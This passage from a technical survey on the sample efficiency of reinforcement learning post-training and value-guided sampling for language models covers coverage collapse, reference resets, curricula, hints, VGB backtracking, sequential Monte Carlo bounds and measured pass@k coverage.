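The barrier disappears if the reward also scores partial answers. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu consider a process reward that is 1 if all the tokens so far are correct and 0 otherwise. When the current model's answer is wrong, their method builds a correct answer token by token. It draws candidates for the next token until one gets a reward of 1, then moves to the next position.

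Each position takes about k tries even if the base model guesses uniformly, so a search costs about Hk queries instead of k^H. The total is about

(Hk + 1/ε) / γ²

In the example with an error of 0.5 per cent, this is 120,000 queries instead of 10^102. A better base model reduces the number further, because one over the token-level likelihood quantile replaces k when it is smaller than k. The base model then only has to be reasonably good at continuing a correct opening. In the experiment with 32 clusters, process rewards raised the average success probability on the four clusters where rewards for complete answers had left it unchanged.

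This relies on a very strong assumption, that the checker is right about every opening and each prompt has only one correct answer, so any departure from that answer is an error. Such a checker is equivalent to the lock that clicks after each correct digit. Anyone who has it can find the full answer to any prompt with about Hk queries, then train on that answer as a labelled example. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu acknowledge that their combination of pre-training and process rewards does no better than supervised training with a well-chosen step size on the same number of labelled examples. They leave open how to learn a process reward efficiently.

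### How training can lose good coverage

So far the trouble has come from a base model with poor coverage. In their work on policy optimization, Huang and colleagues show that REINFORCE can also start with good coverage and lose it. Their example has a single prompt:

| Answer | Reward | Base probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε others | 0 | 1/2 in total |

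Response coverage is 6, so 17 draws from the base model contain the best answer 95 per cent of the time. The model has one adjustable score per answer, and REINFORCE uses exact gradients, so neither sampling noise nor shared weights can cause difficulties. Even so, before the expected reward can settle within ε of the maximum, response coverage must rise above

exp( 1/(4√ε) ) / 7

For ε = 0.0001, this is about ten billion. With a step size of 0.2, training then takes at least 57 billion steps. The expected reward rises at every step while coverage collapses, so someone watching only the reward would not notice the collapse.

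The cause is the factor π_θ(y) in the gradient. At the start the average reward is about 0.5, and both good answers have rewards about 0.5 above that. But the runner-up is twice as likely, so its score rises by 0.167 times the step size, compared with 0.083 for the best answer. This widens its lead, which makes its score rise faster still. Most of the probability that leaves the useless answers goes to the runner-up, and before long the best answer loses probability as well. When the useless answers have almost disappeared, the best answer's reward is only about 3ε above average, and the gradient multiplies this advantage by the answer's tiny probability. With a probability of 10^−10 and ε = 0.0001, each step raises its score by about 3 × 10^−14 times the step size.

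One would expect a KL penalty towards the base model to prevent this, since the base model has good coverage. The penalty has to be weak, though, if the final policy is to be good enough. To be within ε of the maximum, a policy must give the best answer a probability of at least 2/3, which makes it at least twice as likely as the runner-up. Under the base model it is half as likely. The tilt multiplies this ratio by exp(3ε/β), which must therefore be at least 4, and so

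β ≤ 3ε / log 4 ≈ 2.2ε

For ε = 0.0001, β can be at most about 0.0002. If the best answer's probability falls by a factor of a million, the penalty adds only about 0.003 to its effective reward. Coverage therefore collapses before the penalty becomes strong enough to matter. A larger β would protect coverage but keep the final policy too close to the base model. With no penalty, the lower bound on the number of steps is about 10^270.

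Wang and colleagues describe a related loss of variety in small transformers trained to find paths through a 100-node graph. During policy gradient training, the model's paths kept getting less varied even after it reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training problems. A KL penalty preserved more variety but sometimes reduced accuracy.

### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues' solution is to use a strong penalty but move the reference it is measured from. At the start of each round, the current model π_t becomes the new reference. The best policy for the round is then

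π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

Starting from the base model π_0, the factors from T exact rounds multiply to

π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( T · r(y)/β )

This is the tilted distribution for a penalty of β/T. Many strongly penalised rounds therefore lead to the same policy as a single weakly penalised round, but more safely. Each round multiplies the probabilities of the best answers by the largest factor, so their total probability never falls.

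We can also bound the number of rounds. The policy π_T maximises the expected reward minus (β/T) · KL(π ‖ π_0). The base model restricted to the best answers has the highest possible reward and a divergence of log(1/p), where p is now the base probability of a best answer. The expected reward of π_T is therefore below the maximum by at most

(β/T) · log(1/p)

With p = 1/6, β = 1 and ε = 0.0001, about 18,000 rounds are enough.

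Real training only approximates each round's target. Huang and colleagues prove that, if the approximations are close enough, almost the same bound holds and, on most prompts, the chance of a best answer never falls below half its value under the base model. For linear softmax policies, they show that the strong penalty bounds the ratios between the current model, the reference and the round's target by constants, so the gradient stays informative until the model is close to the target. A simplified version of PPO then needs a number of gradient steps proportional to (response coverage)/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors and the scale of the features.

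The theoretical advantage appears only at very high precision. For ε = 0.0001, 1/ε³ is 10^12, more than the 57 billion steps in the lower bound for REINFORCE. In a simulation of a more ordinary case, Huang and colleagues changed the rewards to 1, 0.8 and 0 and gave the best answer a base probability of 1/16. With a fixed reference and a β of 0.04, training took 7,364 steps to reach an expected reward of 0.99. With a β of 1.3 and a reset every 100 steps, it took 2,911 steps, and with a reset every ten steps, it took 520.

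Some developers already reset the reference, and Huang and colleagues cite the training of DeepSeek-R1 and a method called ProRL as examples. But resets only preserve the coverage that the base model has. The number of samples in Huang and colleagues' guarantee still grows in proportion to the initial response coverage, so a base model that succeeds one time in a trillion is as hard to train as before.

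### Splitting one gap into stages

To help such a model, training has to change what the model samples. Suppose that instead of aiming straight for a target with coverage coefficient C, we train the model on K intermediate targets in turn, each with a coefficient of C^(1/K) relative to the one before. Finding one good answer at every stage then takes about

K · C^(1/K)

draws in total, instead of C. For C = 10^12:

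| Stages K | Gap per stage | Total draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 |
| 12 | 10 | 120 |

The minimum is about 75 draws, with 28 stages. In practice, the best number of stages is smaller because each stage needs many good answers and adds its own training.

Splitting the problem into stages leaves the overall gap unchanged. For any answer, the ratio of target to base probability is the product of the ratios at each stage, so the stage coefficients must multiply to at least C. Stages save draws because the number needed depends on the sum of these coefficients instead of their product. No stage should therefore be much harder than the others. If we split a gap of 10^12 into gaps of 10^9 and 10^3, the first still takes a billion draws.

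Each stage needs a task that the current model solves about once in C^(1/K) tries, and a reward for solving it. Training must then make success common before the next stage begins. If the model still succeeds only one time in ten when a stage ends, the next task can take ten times as many tries.

*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a series of stages exists for a class of multi-step problems. The base model picks uniformly among roughly d options at each step, so its chance of solving a problem with ℓ steps is about d^−(ℓ+1), where the extra factor accounts for stopping at the right place. But a model that has learned to solve the problem up to step ℓ needs only about d tries to find the next step. With d = 20 and nine steps, solving the whole problem at once takes about 10^13 tries, while ten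 stages of 20 tries each take 200. Learning reliably takes more tries per stage, perhaps d², but the total remains polynomial.

The theorem requires every opening part of the solution to be a task with a checkable answer. In one of the paper's examples, the full task is to find the parity of the bits at secret positions in a string, and each intermediate task uses only the first few of those positions. The reward for an intermediate task shows whether the first steps are right, which is much the same information as a process reward gives.

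### Hints from a reference solution

When a correct solution is available, revealing part of it makes the task easier. Suppose the task is to write a string of 100 letters without using c. If the prompt supplies the first 90 letters of a correct string, the base model completes it correctly about one time in 58. Once the model has learned to avoid c in the last ten letters, the prompt can supply only the first 80, and so on. Collecting 1,000 correct samples at each of the ten stages takes about 580,000 draws, compared with about 4 × 10^17 for a single correct string without hints.

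The lower bounds for sampling-only methods don't apply to methods that use a reference solution, because the solution contains information that sampling would otherwise have to find. One option is to train on the reference solution directly. *POPE* (2026) instead uses it only to guide the model's own attempts, and trains on those attempts. For each hard problem, it looks for a short opening of the solution that lets the base model succeed at least once.

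Other methods differ in how they choose the hint. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) first lets the model try alone and, if every attempt fails, reveals a fixed fraction of the solution in the next pass through the data. It keeps a guided answer only if it scores higher than all the unguided ones. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints from the reference solution and a failed attempt. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes revealing partial solutions to hard problems during reinforcement learning and gradually reducing the share revealed.

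All of these methods face the problem that the model has to work without hints afterwards. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, computes the loss for a prompt that includes the hint, but removes the hint at test time. Let a be the chance that the model writes the revealed opening without the hint, and b the chance that it then finishes correctly. Its chance of solving the problem is then at least a · b. Training with hints directly improves only b. If a is 10^−4 and b is 10^−2, raising b to nearly 1 raises the product from 10^−6 to nearly 10^−4.

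That may be enough for unguided sampling to succeed occasionally, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then improve the model. This would explain why *POPE* trains on equal numbers of guided and unguided problems. The paper reports that models gradually learned to solve hard problems without hints, including problems on which standard reinforcement learning had failed.

The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) reports the effect of hints on a large model that handles images and text. Without hints, the model failed all four attempts on 25.56 per cent of about 8,000 problems from its reinforcement learning data. This share fell as the hints became more complete. Training with partial solutions raised the average score on the OpenCompass benchmarks from 79.41 to 80.13. The gain is small, but many of these problems may not have needed hints, because a model that solves a problem one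 time in five still fails four attempts in a row 41 per cent of the time.

### From easier to harder problems

Another way to create stages is to train on easier problems first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested this on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. Every method trained on 12,800 samples. One curriculum that moved gradually from easy to hard problems included 3,580 hard samples and did better than GRPO trained on only hard ones.

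This shows that hard problems alone make poor training data, but not that the order matters. An even mixture of four difficulty levels used only 3,200 hard samples. A mixture can also act as a curriculum even if the order isn't planned. At first the hard problems produce almost no gradient, and the model learns from the easy ones. If that raises its success rate on the hard problems, the model starts learning from them too. Bu and colleagues cite theoretical work that finds this pattern in graph problems. Learning is fast when a reasonable share of the problems are short, but training only on long ones produces exponentially small gradients.

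*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tracked which training problems a model could solve within 256 attempts. After rounds of curriculum training, the model solved some problems on which all 256 attempts had previously failed. But a model that solves a problem 0.3 per cent of the time fails 256 times in a row almost half the time, so the success rate on some of these problems may only have risen from just below that level to just above it. The result is good evidence that curricula let training use more problems, but it doesn't show that they overcome exponentially poor coverage.

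### Rare demonstrations of a longer method

A base model may also have learned a reliable method but seldom use it. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using the parity of d bits, where each bit is 1 or −1 and the answer is the product of all the bits. A fraction q of the training examples include the running product after every bit. The rest give only the final answer, which is very hard to learn to predict in one step.

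After pre-training, the model writes a long, correct answer with probability q and otherwise guesses, so it is right with probability (1 + q)/2. If it always picks the most likely next token, it does no better than chance when q is below 1/3. It writes the first bit and then stops, because the probability of continuing after that token is 2q/(1 + q), which is less than a half.

Now let the model train repeatedly on its own correct answers. All its long answers are correct, but only half its short ones are, so the share of long answers changes to

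q / ( q + (1 − q)/2 ) = 2q / (1 + q)

This doubles the odds q/(1 − q) each round. Starting from 1 per cent, q passes 1/3 after six rounds. If short guesses were right with probability s, the odds would grow by a factor of 1/s each round, so rewards separate the two kinds of answer fastest when guesses are rarely right.

The number of rounds is only logarithmic in 1/q, but the first round must sample some long answers, each of which takes about 1/q draws. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a linear model learns parity in polynomial time as long as q is not exponentially small in d. The success probability would be a misleading measure of coverage here because it is never below a half, and a lucky guess does not help the model learn to compute parity.

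In their experiments with 50 bits and a q of 0.25, small transformers were still at chance after about ten million pre-training examples. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100 per cent with a tiny fraction as many examples, and their answers grew from one token to 50. Llama 3.2 3B behaved similarly on school mathematics after fine-tuning on data in which only 5 per cent of the solutions showed their reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly made it as accurate as a model fine-tuned only on full solutions.

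The approach failed on seven-digit multiplication when only 10 per cent of the examples showed the working. In three runs, pre-training did not teach the model the long method, and reinforcement learning could not make up for this.

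## Guiding generation with scores for partial answers

Rewards for partial answers let reinforcement learning succeed even on prompts where the base model does no better than guessing. The same kind of score can also guide generation without changing the base model. The amount of sampling this saves depends on the quality of the scores, and the ideal score is the value function.

### The value function and the next-step rule

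Write τ(y) for the weight that the target gives a complete answer y before dividing by Z. This is exp(r(y)/β) for the tilted distribution, and 1 or 0 for a target restricted to correct answers. The value of a partial answer is its expected final weight if the base model completes it:

V(y_1, …, y_h) = average of τ(y) over the base model's completions of y_1, …, y_h

When the target is restricted to correct answers, V is the probability that the base model will complete a partial answer correctly. V equals τ(y) for a complete answer and Z for the empty answer.

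To find the target's probability for an opening, add up the probabilities of all the answers that begin with it:

π*(y_1, …, y_h) = Σ π_ref(y) · τ(y) / Z = π_ref(y_1, …, y_h) · V(y_1, …, y_h) / Z

Dividing this by the same formula for the opening without its last step gives

π*(y_h | y_1, …, y_(h−1)) = π_ref(y_h | y_1, …, y_(h−1)) · V(y_1, …, y_h) / V(y_1, …, y_(h−1))

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the target's next-step probabilities are proportional to the base model's probability times the value after that step. A method with access to V can therefore draw an exact sample from the target by generating from left to right.

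Step-level rejection sampling does this by drawing a candidate for the next step from the base model and accepting it with a probability proportional to its value. The average number of draws per step is at most the step-level coverage, so an answer of H steps takes at most about

H · (step-level coverage)

draws, compared with C draws of complete answers. As with training in stages, the overall gap between target and base model stays the same, but the cost is a sum over steps instead of a product.

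In the task of writing H letters without a c, a clean opening of h letters has the value

V = (2/3)^(H−h)

and an opening that contains a c has the value zero. Adding an a or a b raises the value by a factor of 3/2, so the rule gives each of them a probability of 1/3 · 3/2, or 1/2, which is what the target requires. The step-level coverage is 1.5, so a correct string of 100 letters takes about 150 draws of single letters.

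The rule uses V to set probabilities. Beam search instead extends a fixed number of openings at every step and keeps those with the highest values, which can fail badly. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the base model writes 100 bits by coin flip. A string that starts with 1 has a reward of 2^−49, whatever follows. A string that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last 50 bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The value after a first 0 is 2^−50, half the value after a first 1. Unless beam search keeps more than 2^49 openings, it therefore drops every opening that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 2^−49. Sampling in proportion to value starts with 0 a third of the time and then always gets the full reward.

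### Why the values are hard to obtain

But computing V is generally as hard as the original problem. For the logical formulas from the discussion of NP-completeness, the value of a partial setting of the variables is the share of settings of the remaining variables that satisfy the formula. Anyone who could tell whether this share is zero could find a solution, if one exists, by fixing one variable at a time and always keeping the share above zero. So no fast method can compute V for every formula unless P = NP.

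In practice, people estimate V by having the base model complete an opening many times and averaging the results, or by training a network to predict the result from the opening. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictions converge to V. But if every completion fails, every training example has the result zero, and the network learns to predict zero for every opening.

Suppose the only correct answer is a hidden string of 100 bits and the base model chooses each bit with equal probability. If the partial answer is correct so far and 20 bits remain, about one completion in a million is correct. With 40 bits remaining, it is about one in 10^12. A method that samples a million completions to score each partial answer can therefore recognise a correct one only over roughly the last 20 bits, and has to guess the first 80.

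Rohatgi and colleagues use this to show why errors should be measured relative to V. They consider a score that is zero for the first half of a hidden string and exact for the second half. For 100 bits, its error never exceeds 2^−50, which would look excellent in a test of the network's predictions. Yet any method needs exponentially many queries to find an opening with a non-zero score. An absolute error of at most a small fraction of Z would also be enough, after a simple correction, but random completions need more than 1/p samples to reach that accuracy when p is small.

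V can still be learned in some cases. Completions succeed more often near the end of an answer, so the estimates are good there. These estimates help if something else supplies a correct opening, such as part of a reference solution.

V may also follow a simple pattern. In the task where the reward is the fraction of ones and β is 1/H, log V is the number of ones so far plus a constant for each bit still to come. A method can learn this pattern from ordinary strings, in which about half the bits are ones, and apply it to strings with far more ones than the base model ever produces. A scorer can also learn a pattern from a related problem. In the task where strings must not contain a c, a scorer trained on strings of ten letters, where one completion in 58 succeeds, can learn that any string with a c fails. That is enough for strings of 100 letters, because only the relative values of the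 candidates affect the next step. Mathematical proofs are unlikely to be this regular, and Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when ordinary training produces scores accurate enough for their guarantees.

### Small errors and delayed scores

Suppose we use an approximate score V̂ in place of V in the next-step rule. Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples in which a seemingly harmless error in V̂ ruins the result.

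In the first, the task is to avoid the letter c, and V̂ equals V except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the opening ends in a. Step-level sampling then writes an a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. With ε = 0.1, this is 52.4 per cent. Every string is still correct, but the distribution drifts away from the target as strings get longer:

| Length H | Average number of a's | Under the target | Total variation distance |
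|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.4 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 524 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 5,000 | 0.98 |

At 10,000 letters, the two distributions barely overlap. The distance between them grows like ε√H until it approaches 1, so ε must shrink as answers get longer to keep the distributions close.

The second example uses the task with many ones and a score that arrives one step late:

V̂(y_1, …, y_h) = V(y_1, …, y_(h−1))

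This score is always within a factor of two of the true value. But it is the same whether the newest bit is 0 or 1, so it doesn't affect which bit is chosen, and step-level sampling reproduces the base model. The penalised objective J is 0.50 at every length, compared with 0.62 for the target. Delays like this are plausible in practice, since it is often easier to see that a finished line of a proof is wrong than to foresee the mistake halfway through the line.

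Both scores violate an equation that the true values satisfy:

V(opening) = average of V(opening plus next step), with the next step drawn from the base model

A score that satisfies this equation everywhere is the exact value function for some other set of final weights, and step-level sampling with it samples exactly from the target those weights define. If those weights are within a factor of 1 + ε of the true ones, each answer's probability is off by at most a factor of (1 + ε)², however long the answer is. Training a network to predict results does not by itself make it satisfy the equation. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why scores derived implicitly from a model's own probabilities, which satisfy it automatically, seem to guide generation better.

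### Generation that can backtrack

A delayed score can't help choose the next bit, but one step later it shows whether the choice was good. Rohatgi and colleagues use this in an algorithm called VGB, for value-guided sampling with backtracking. It treats all possible openings as a tree, with the empty answer at the root and the complete answers as leaves, and moves around this tree at random:

1. Start with the empty answer.
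2. With probability 1/2, stay put for this move. (The proof of convergence needs this.)
3. Otherwise, give the option of deleting the last step the weight V̂(current opening), and give each possible next step the weight π_ref(next) · V̂(current opening plus next). Pick one option with probability proportional to its weight. The empty answer has nothing to delete, and a complete answer can only lose its last step.
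4. After a fixed number of moves, return the current text if it is complete, and otherwise start again.

The only change from step-level sampling is the option to delete. To see why it helps, we can multiply all the weights at an opening by that opening's base probability. Each connection between an opening and a one-step extension then has the same weight in both directions, π_ref(extension) · V̂(extension). In the long run, such a walk visits each point of the tree in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A complete answer has only one connection, with weight π_ref(y) · τ(y) if the final scores are exact, so the walk visits complete answers in exactly the target's proportions. Errors in the scores of partial answers change how long the walk spends at them, but not these proportions.

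With the delayed score, VGB still adds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. But on its next move, it continues 59 per cent of the time after a 1 and 35 per cent of the time after a 0. It therefore deletes zeros more often than ones, which produces the right proportion of each.

The main guarantee assumes exact scores for complete answers and partial scores within a factor of 1 + ε of V. The walk then gets as close to the target as desired after about

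H² · (1 + ε)^4

moves, apart from logarithmic factors. At that point it is at a complete answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so it may need on the order of H restarts. The total is about H³ moves, and a modified walk would reduce this to about H². Errors of up to a factor of two, which defeated step-level sampling, raise the bound on each run by a factor of only 16. The walk is a generalisation of one that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989, which turns rough counts of a problem's solutions into nearly perfect random samples of them.

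A trained network rarely comes with a bound on its error for every opening, so Rohatgi and colleagues also analyse errors that are small on average over openings drawn from the target. VGB's output then covers the target well: except for a share δ of the target, no answer is more than 48H(1 + ε)²/δ times as likely under the target as under VGB. With H = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, this factor is 192,000. The number of draws that best-of-N needs from VGB therefore grows only in proportion to H. However, the bound on the number of moves per draw grows like H^5/δ^4, so the result shows that the running time is polynomial but doesn't give a practical estimate of it.

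The error has to be averaged over the target's openings, but random completions provide data about the base model's openings. Suppose good answers begin with H/2 zeros, and one hidden continuation of that opening has half of the target's probability. A score can leave out this continuation completely and still have a tiny average error under the base model, which almost never writes H/2 zeros in a row. If the method has no information besides these scores, no amount of computation will reveal the continuation.

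### Experiments with VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB mostly with trained scores. To save time, they stopped each walk at the first complete answer, although this can bias the results.

One task imitates the delayed score. An answer consists of blocks of four or five bits, and the base model sets the last bit of each block to 1 if the other bits contain an odd number of ones. An answer is correct if the last bit of every block is 0. The network quickly learned to recognise a wrong last bit but took much longer to learn to predict one from the bits before it. Between these two points in training, step-level sampling gets each block right about half the time, so with ten blocks it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. VGB can delete a bad block and try again. After the earliest stages of training, it found correct answers faster than step-level sampling, and its advantage grew with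 length.

For another task, they trained a small transformer on balanced strings of brackets, 80 per cent of them square, and had it complete a string that began with only round ones. They compared VGB with methods that draw several blocks of tokens and choose one by its score. With a similar number of model queries, no setting of these methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

Two more realistic tests used the language model Qwen-2.5-0.5B. In one, the model wrote test cases for a Python function, and VGB matched the target's distribution of lengths better than step-level sampling did, with an error of 70 (standard error about 8) against 92 (about 7). The two methods did about equally well on the types of object and the number of distinct test cases.

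In the other test, the model had to write an English sentence of H = 32 tokens without the letter e. The score came from a formula instead of a trained network. It was α^(H−h) for an opening of h tokens without an e, and zero for any opening with one. With α = 2/3, this is the exact value function of the task without a c. It is only approximate here because the chance of avoiding an e in English depends on the words already chosen. Step-level sampling with this score avoids an e only at the last moment, when few natural continuations may be left, while VGB can go back and rephrase. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from step-level sampling for a wide range of α, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities.

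Most of these gains required more computation than step-level sampling. The models were small and the answers short, so the experiments support the explanation of how errors accumulate but don't show that backtracking is worth the extra computation for long mathematical reasoning.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo deals with bad steps by working on N partial answers in parallel, called particles. In its simplest form:

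1. The base model adds one step to each particle.
2. Each particle receives the weight V̂(after the step) / V̂(before the step).
3. The method draws N particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Promising particles are likely to be copied and poor ones to disappear.
4. It repeats this until the answers are complete, then returns one of the last N at random.

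In the task of writing a string without a c, about a third of the particles write a c at each step, and the method replaces them with copies of particles that have not. With 100 particles and strings of 100 letters, it draws 10,000 letters and almost always returns a correct string. Best-of-100 draws the same number of letters but succeeds with probability about 2.5 × 10^−16.

Zhu and Lu measure the quality of the score by its Bellman error, which is how far it departs from the averaging equation above. The Bellman error is at most ε if V̂(opening) and the average of V̂ one step later are always within a factor of 1 + ε of each other. They also assume that the score changes by at most a factor of L per step. For an answer of T steps, sequential Monte Carlo then comes within a total variation distance δ of the target if

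N ≥ L^6 · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

If ε is at most 1/T, the power of 1 + ε stays below e^6, or about 403. The number of particles then grows in proportion to T, and the total work is about L^6 · T²/δ. With a larger Bellman error, the bound grows exponentially with T.

They prove that this is partly unavoidable. A method that always comes within 1/3 of the target needs time at least proportional to

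(1 + ε)^(2T/3)

for any ε up to L − 1. This follows from their lower bound of L^(2T/3). A score that changes by at most a factor of 1 + ε per step also has a Bellman error of at most ε, so the same bound applies with 1 + ε in place of L. For T = 1,000, the two exponential factors are:

| Bellman error ε | Lower bound, any method | Factor in the bound on N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 760 | 8 × 10^25 |
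| 0.1 | 4 × 10^27 | 10^248 |

An error of 1 per cent per step therefore falls in the wide range where theory neither guarantees success nor rules it out, while an error of 10 per cent rules out success in the worst case.

This is consistent with VGB's guarantee, which tolerates errors of a factor of two at any length, because the two results limit different errors. VGB's guarantee requires every score to be within a fixed factor of the true value. The Bellman error compares only neighbouring scores, and a discrepancy of 1 + ε at each step can compound to a factor of (1 + ε)^T by the beginning of the answer. Conversely, the delayed score has a Bellman error as high as 0.86, which makes Zhu and Lu's bound on N exponential, but the score stays within a factor of two of V, so VGB needs only polynomial time.

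Zhu and Lu also show that plain step-level sampling has an error of at most 2Tε in total variation distance. Extra computation does not reduce this error. To remove it, they add a Metropolis–Hastings correction, which generates complete guided answers one after another and accepts or rejects each. When ε is of order 1/T, the corrected method takes time proportional to L · T³, ignoring logarithmic factors. It is slower than sequential Monte Carlo for long answers but better when high accuracy is needed. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the work of sequential Monte Carlo by 100 and that of the corrected method by about three.

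### The quadratic limit and test-time training

With exact scores, sampling n bits takes about n queries. With scores that are off by up to a constant factor R, the best walks of the Sinclair–Jerrum type take about n². Thomas Hayes and Alistair Sinclair asked in 2010 whether any method could do substantially better. Golowich and colleagues proved in June 2026 that none can. A method that always comes within 1/10 of the target needs at least about n²/log² n queries, even if the scores of complete answers are exact.

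In the hard problem, one value of the first bit is noticeably more likely than the other under the target, and an accurate sampler has to discover which. Both values have the same score, but further down the tree, about (log n)/n of the scores are lower on the less likely side. Checking one score is therefore like tossing a coin with a bias of about (log n)/n, which takes about (n/log n)² tosses to detect. Most strings have a score of zero, which prevents a method from skipping ahead and learning about many places in the tree with one query.

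A method can beat this limit if it knows that the target is one of K candidate distributions. In the simplest version of Golowich and colleagues' algorithm, the method averages the candidates and writes an answer by sampling from this mixture. If the score of some possible next token implies a probability more than 2R times the mixture's, the method stops and discards all the candidates that are inconsistent with this score. Each surviving candidate gives that opening at least twice the mixture's probability, so at most half of the candidates can survive. After at most log_2 K such rounds, the mixture is close enough to the target for rejection sampling to work. A refined version needs a number of queries proportional to

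n · √(log K)

ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on R and the size of the vocabulary.

In this model of test-time training, the mixture represents the current language model, and discarding candidates represents a weight update. The advantage comes from the fact that the updates can produce only a limited set of distributions.

For a million candidates and answers of 10,000 bits, the formula gives about 37,000 queries instead of 100 million. But the proven bound also contains a factor of R^12 and another for the vocabulary size. When R = 2 and the vocabulary is just 0 and 1, these multiply to 8,192, so the bound improves on n² only for answers longer than about 30,000 bits. The algorithm also has to go through all K candidates, which would be impossible for the set of distributions a neural network can represent. And it starts from scores that are already within a constant factor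 of the truth, so it reduces the number of queries from quadratic to nearly linear but doesn't help when uninformative scores make that number exponential.

### Learning the values from rewards for complete answers

All of these methods need someone to supply the scores. Foster and colleagues prove that a method can learn them efficiently from rewards for complete answers, under a strong assumption about the target. After every opening, the target's next-step probabilities must have the form

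π*(y_h | y_1, …, y_(h−1)) ∝ π_ref(y_h | y_1, …, y_(h−1)) · exp( θ_h · φ_h(y_1, …, y_h) / β )

where φ_h is a vector of d known features and θ_h is a vector of unknown weights. By the next-step rule, this means that β · log V is linear in the features, apart from a term that is the same for all candidates. The task with many ones satisfies the assumption with a single feature, the value of the newest bit.

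The algorithm is a version of SpannerSampling that learns the weights for each step, starting with the last and working backwards. For each step, it builds a separate spanner made up of openings of answers instead of complete answers. It must be able to restart generation from any opening, which language models allow.

The number of rewards is polynomial in d, H, 1/ε and a few other parameters, where ε is the permitted shortfall in the objective. The number of samples is polynomial in the same parameters and the step-level coverage, rather than the coverage coefficient C. The bounds do not depend on the number of possible steps, so a step can be as long as a lemma in a proof. Foster and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof of concept, since its polynomials are much larger than those for SpannerSampling.

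The assumption about the target is strong. Linear rewards do not guarantee it, and it must fail for hidden strings. If one string of H bits is correct and the base model chooses each bit by a coin flip, the step-level coverage is at most 2, so the theorem would guarantee a solution in polynomial time. But the hidden-answer proof shows that finding the string takes about 2^H tries, so no moderate number of fixed features can describe the targets for all possible hidden strings. Such a target strongly favours one particular bit after a correct opening and favours neither bit after any other opening. The features would therefore have to encode which openings are correct, which is what the method was supposed to learn.

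## Measured coverage of real language models

We know the success probability p exactly in the theory's constructed tasks, but for a real model and problem, researchers have to estimate p from sampled answers. This works only when coverage is fairly good.

### What a sample can show

If k draws contain no correct answer, we can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3/k. Of the experiments described here that covered many problems, the largest used 10,000 draws per problem, so p is probably below 0.0003 for any problem that stayed unsolved, but it could be 10^−5 or 10^−500. Sampling therefore can't directly show that coverage is exponentially small, so we have to infer it, for example by measuring p on short versions of a task and extrapolating to longer ones.

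The correct answers in a sample can also be lucky guesses. Every answer in the AIME mathematics competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one 23 per cent of the time, and 1,024 guesses 64 per cent of the time. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) checked 105 correct answers to school mathematics problems by hand and found valid reasoning in over 90 per cent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did a similar check by hand on AIME problems that a base model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. Five of the six problems that could be judged had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. Guessing therefore accounts for some rare successes but is not the main explanation.

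Faulty checkers cause the opposite error by rejecting correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 programming problems in the CodeContests collection had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. Among their school mathematics problems, the larger of their two main models failed all 10,000 attempts on only one, and the official answer to that problem was wrong.

Measured coverage also depends on the sampling settings. Many of these experiments use a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and a "top-p" of 0.95, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. A correct answer that needs a discarded token then has a probability of exactly zero. Coverage measured with these settings can be higher or lower than that of π_ref.

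### Sampling up to 10,000 answers

Brown and colleagues measured how many problems a model solves at least once as the number of draws grows. For MATH, they used a random subset of 128 problems.

| Model | Task | Solved with one draw | Solved with many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 draws) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 draws) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (software repairs) | 15.9% | 56% (250 draws) |
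| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 draws) |

Pythia-160M is tiny, yet it reached a correct final answer to more than half of these competition problems. Pythia's zeros on CodeContests may be due to its training data, which Brown and colleagues believe contained less code than the other models' data.

The averages don't show how much p varies between problems. If Gemma-2B had its average p of 0.0002 on every problem, 10,000 draws per problem would solve 86 per cent of them. The actual figure was 7.1 per cent, so most of its successes must come from a few problems, and p must be far below the average on most of the others.

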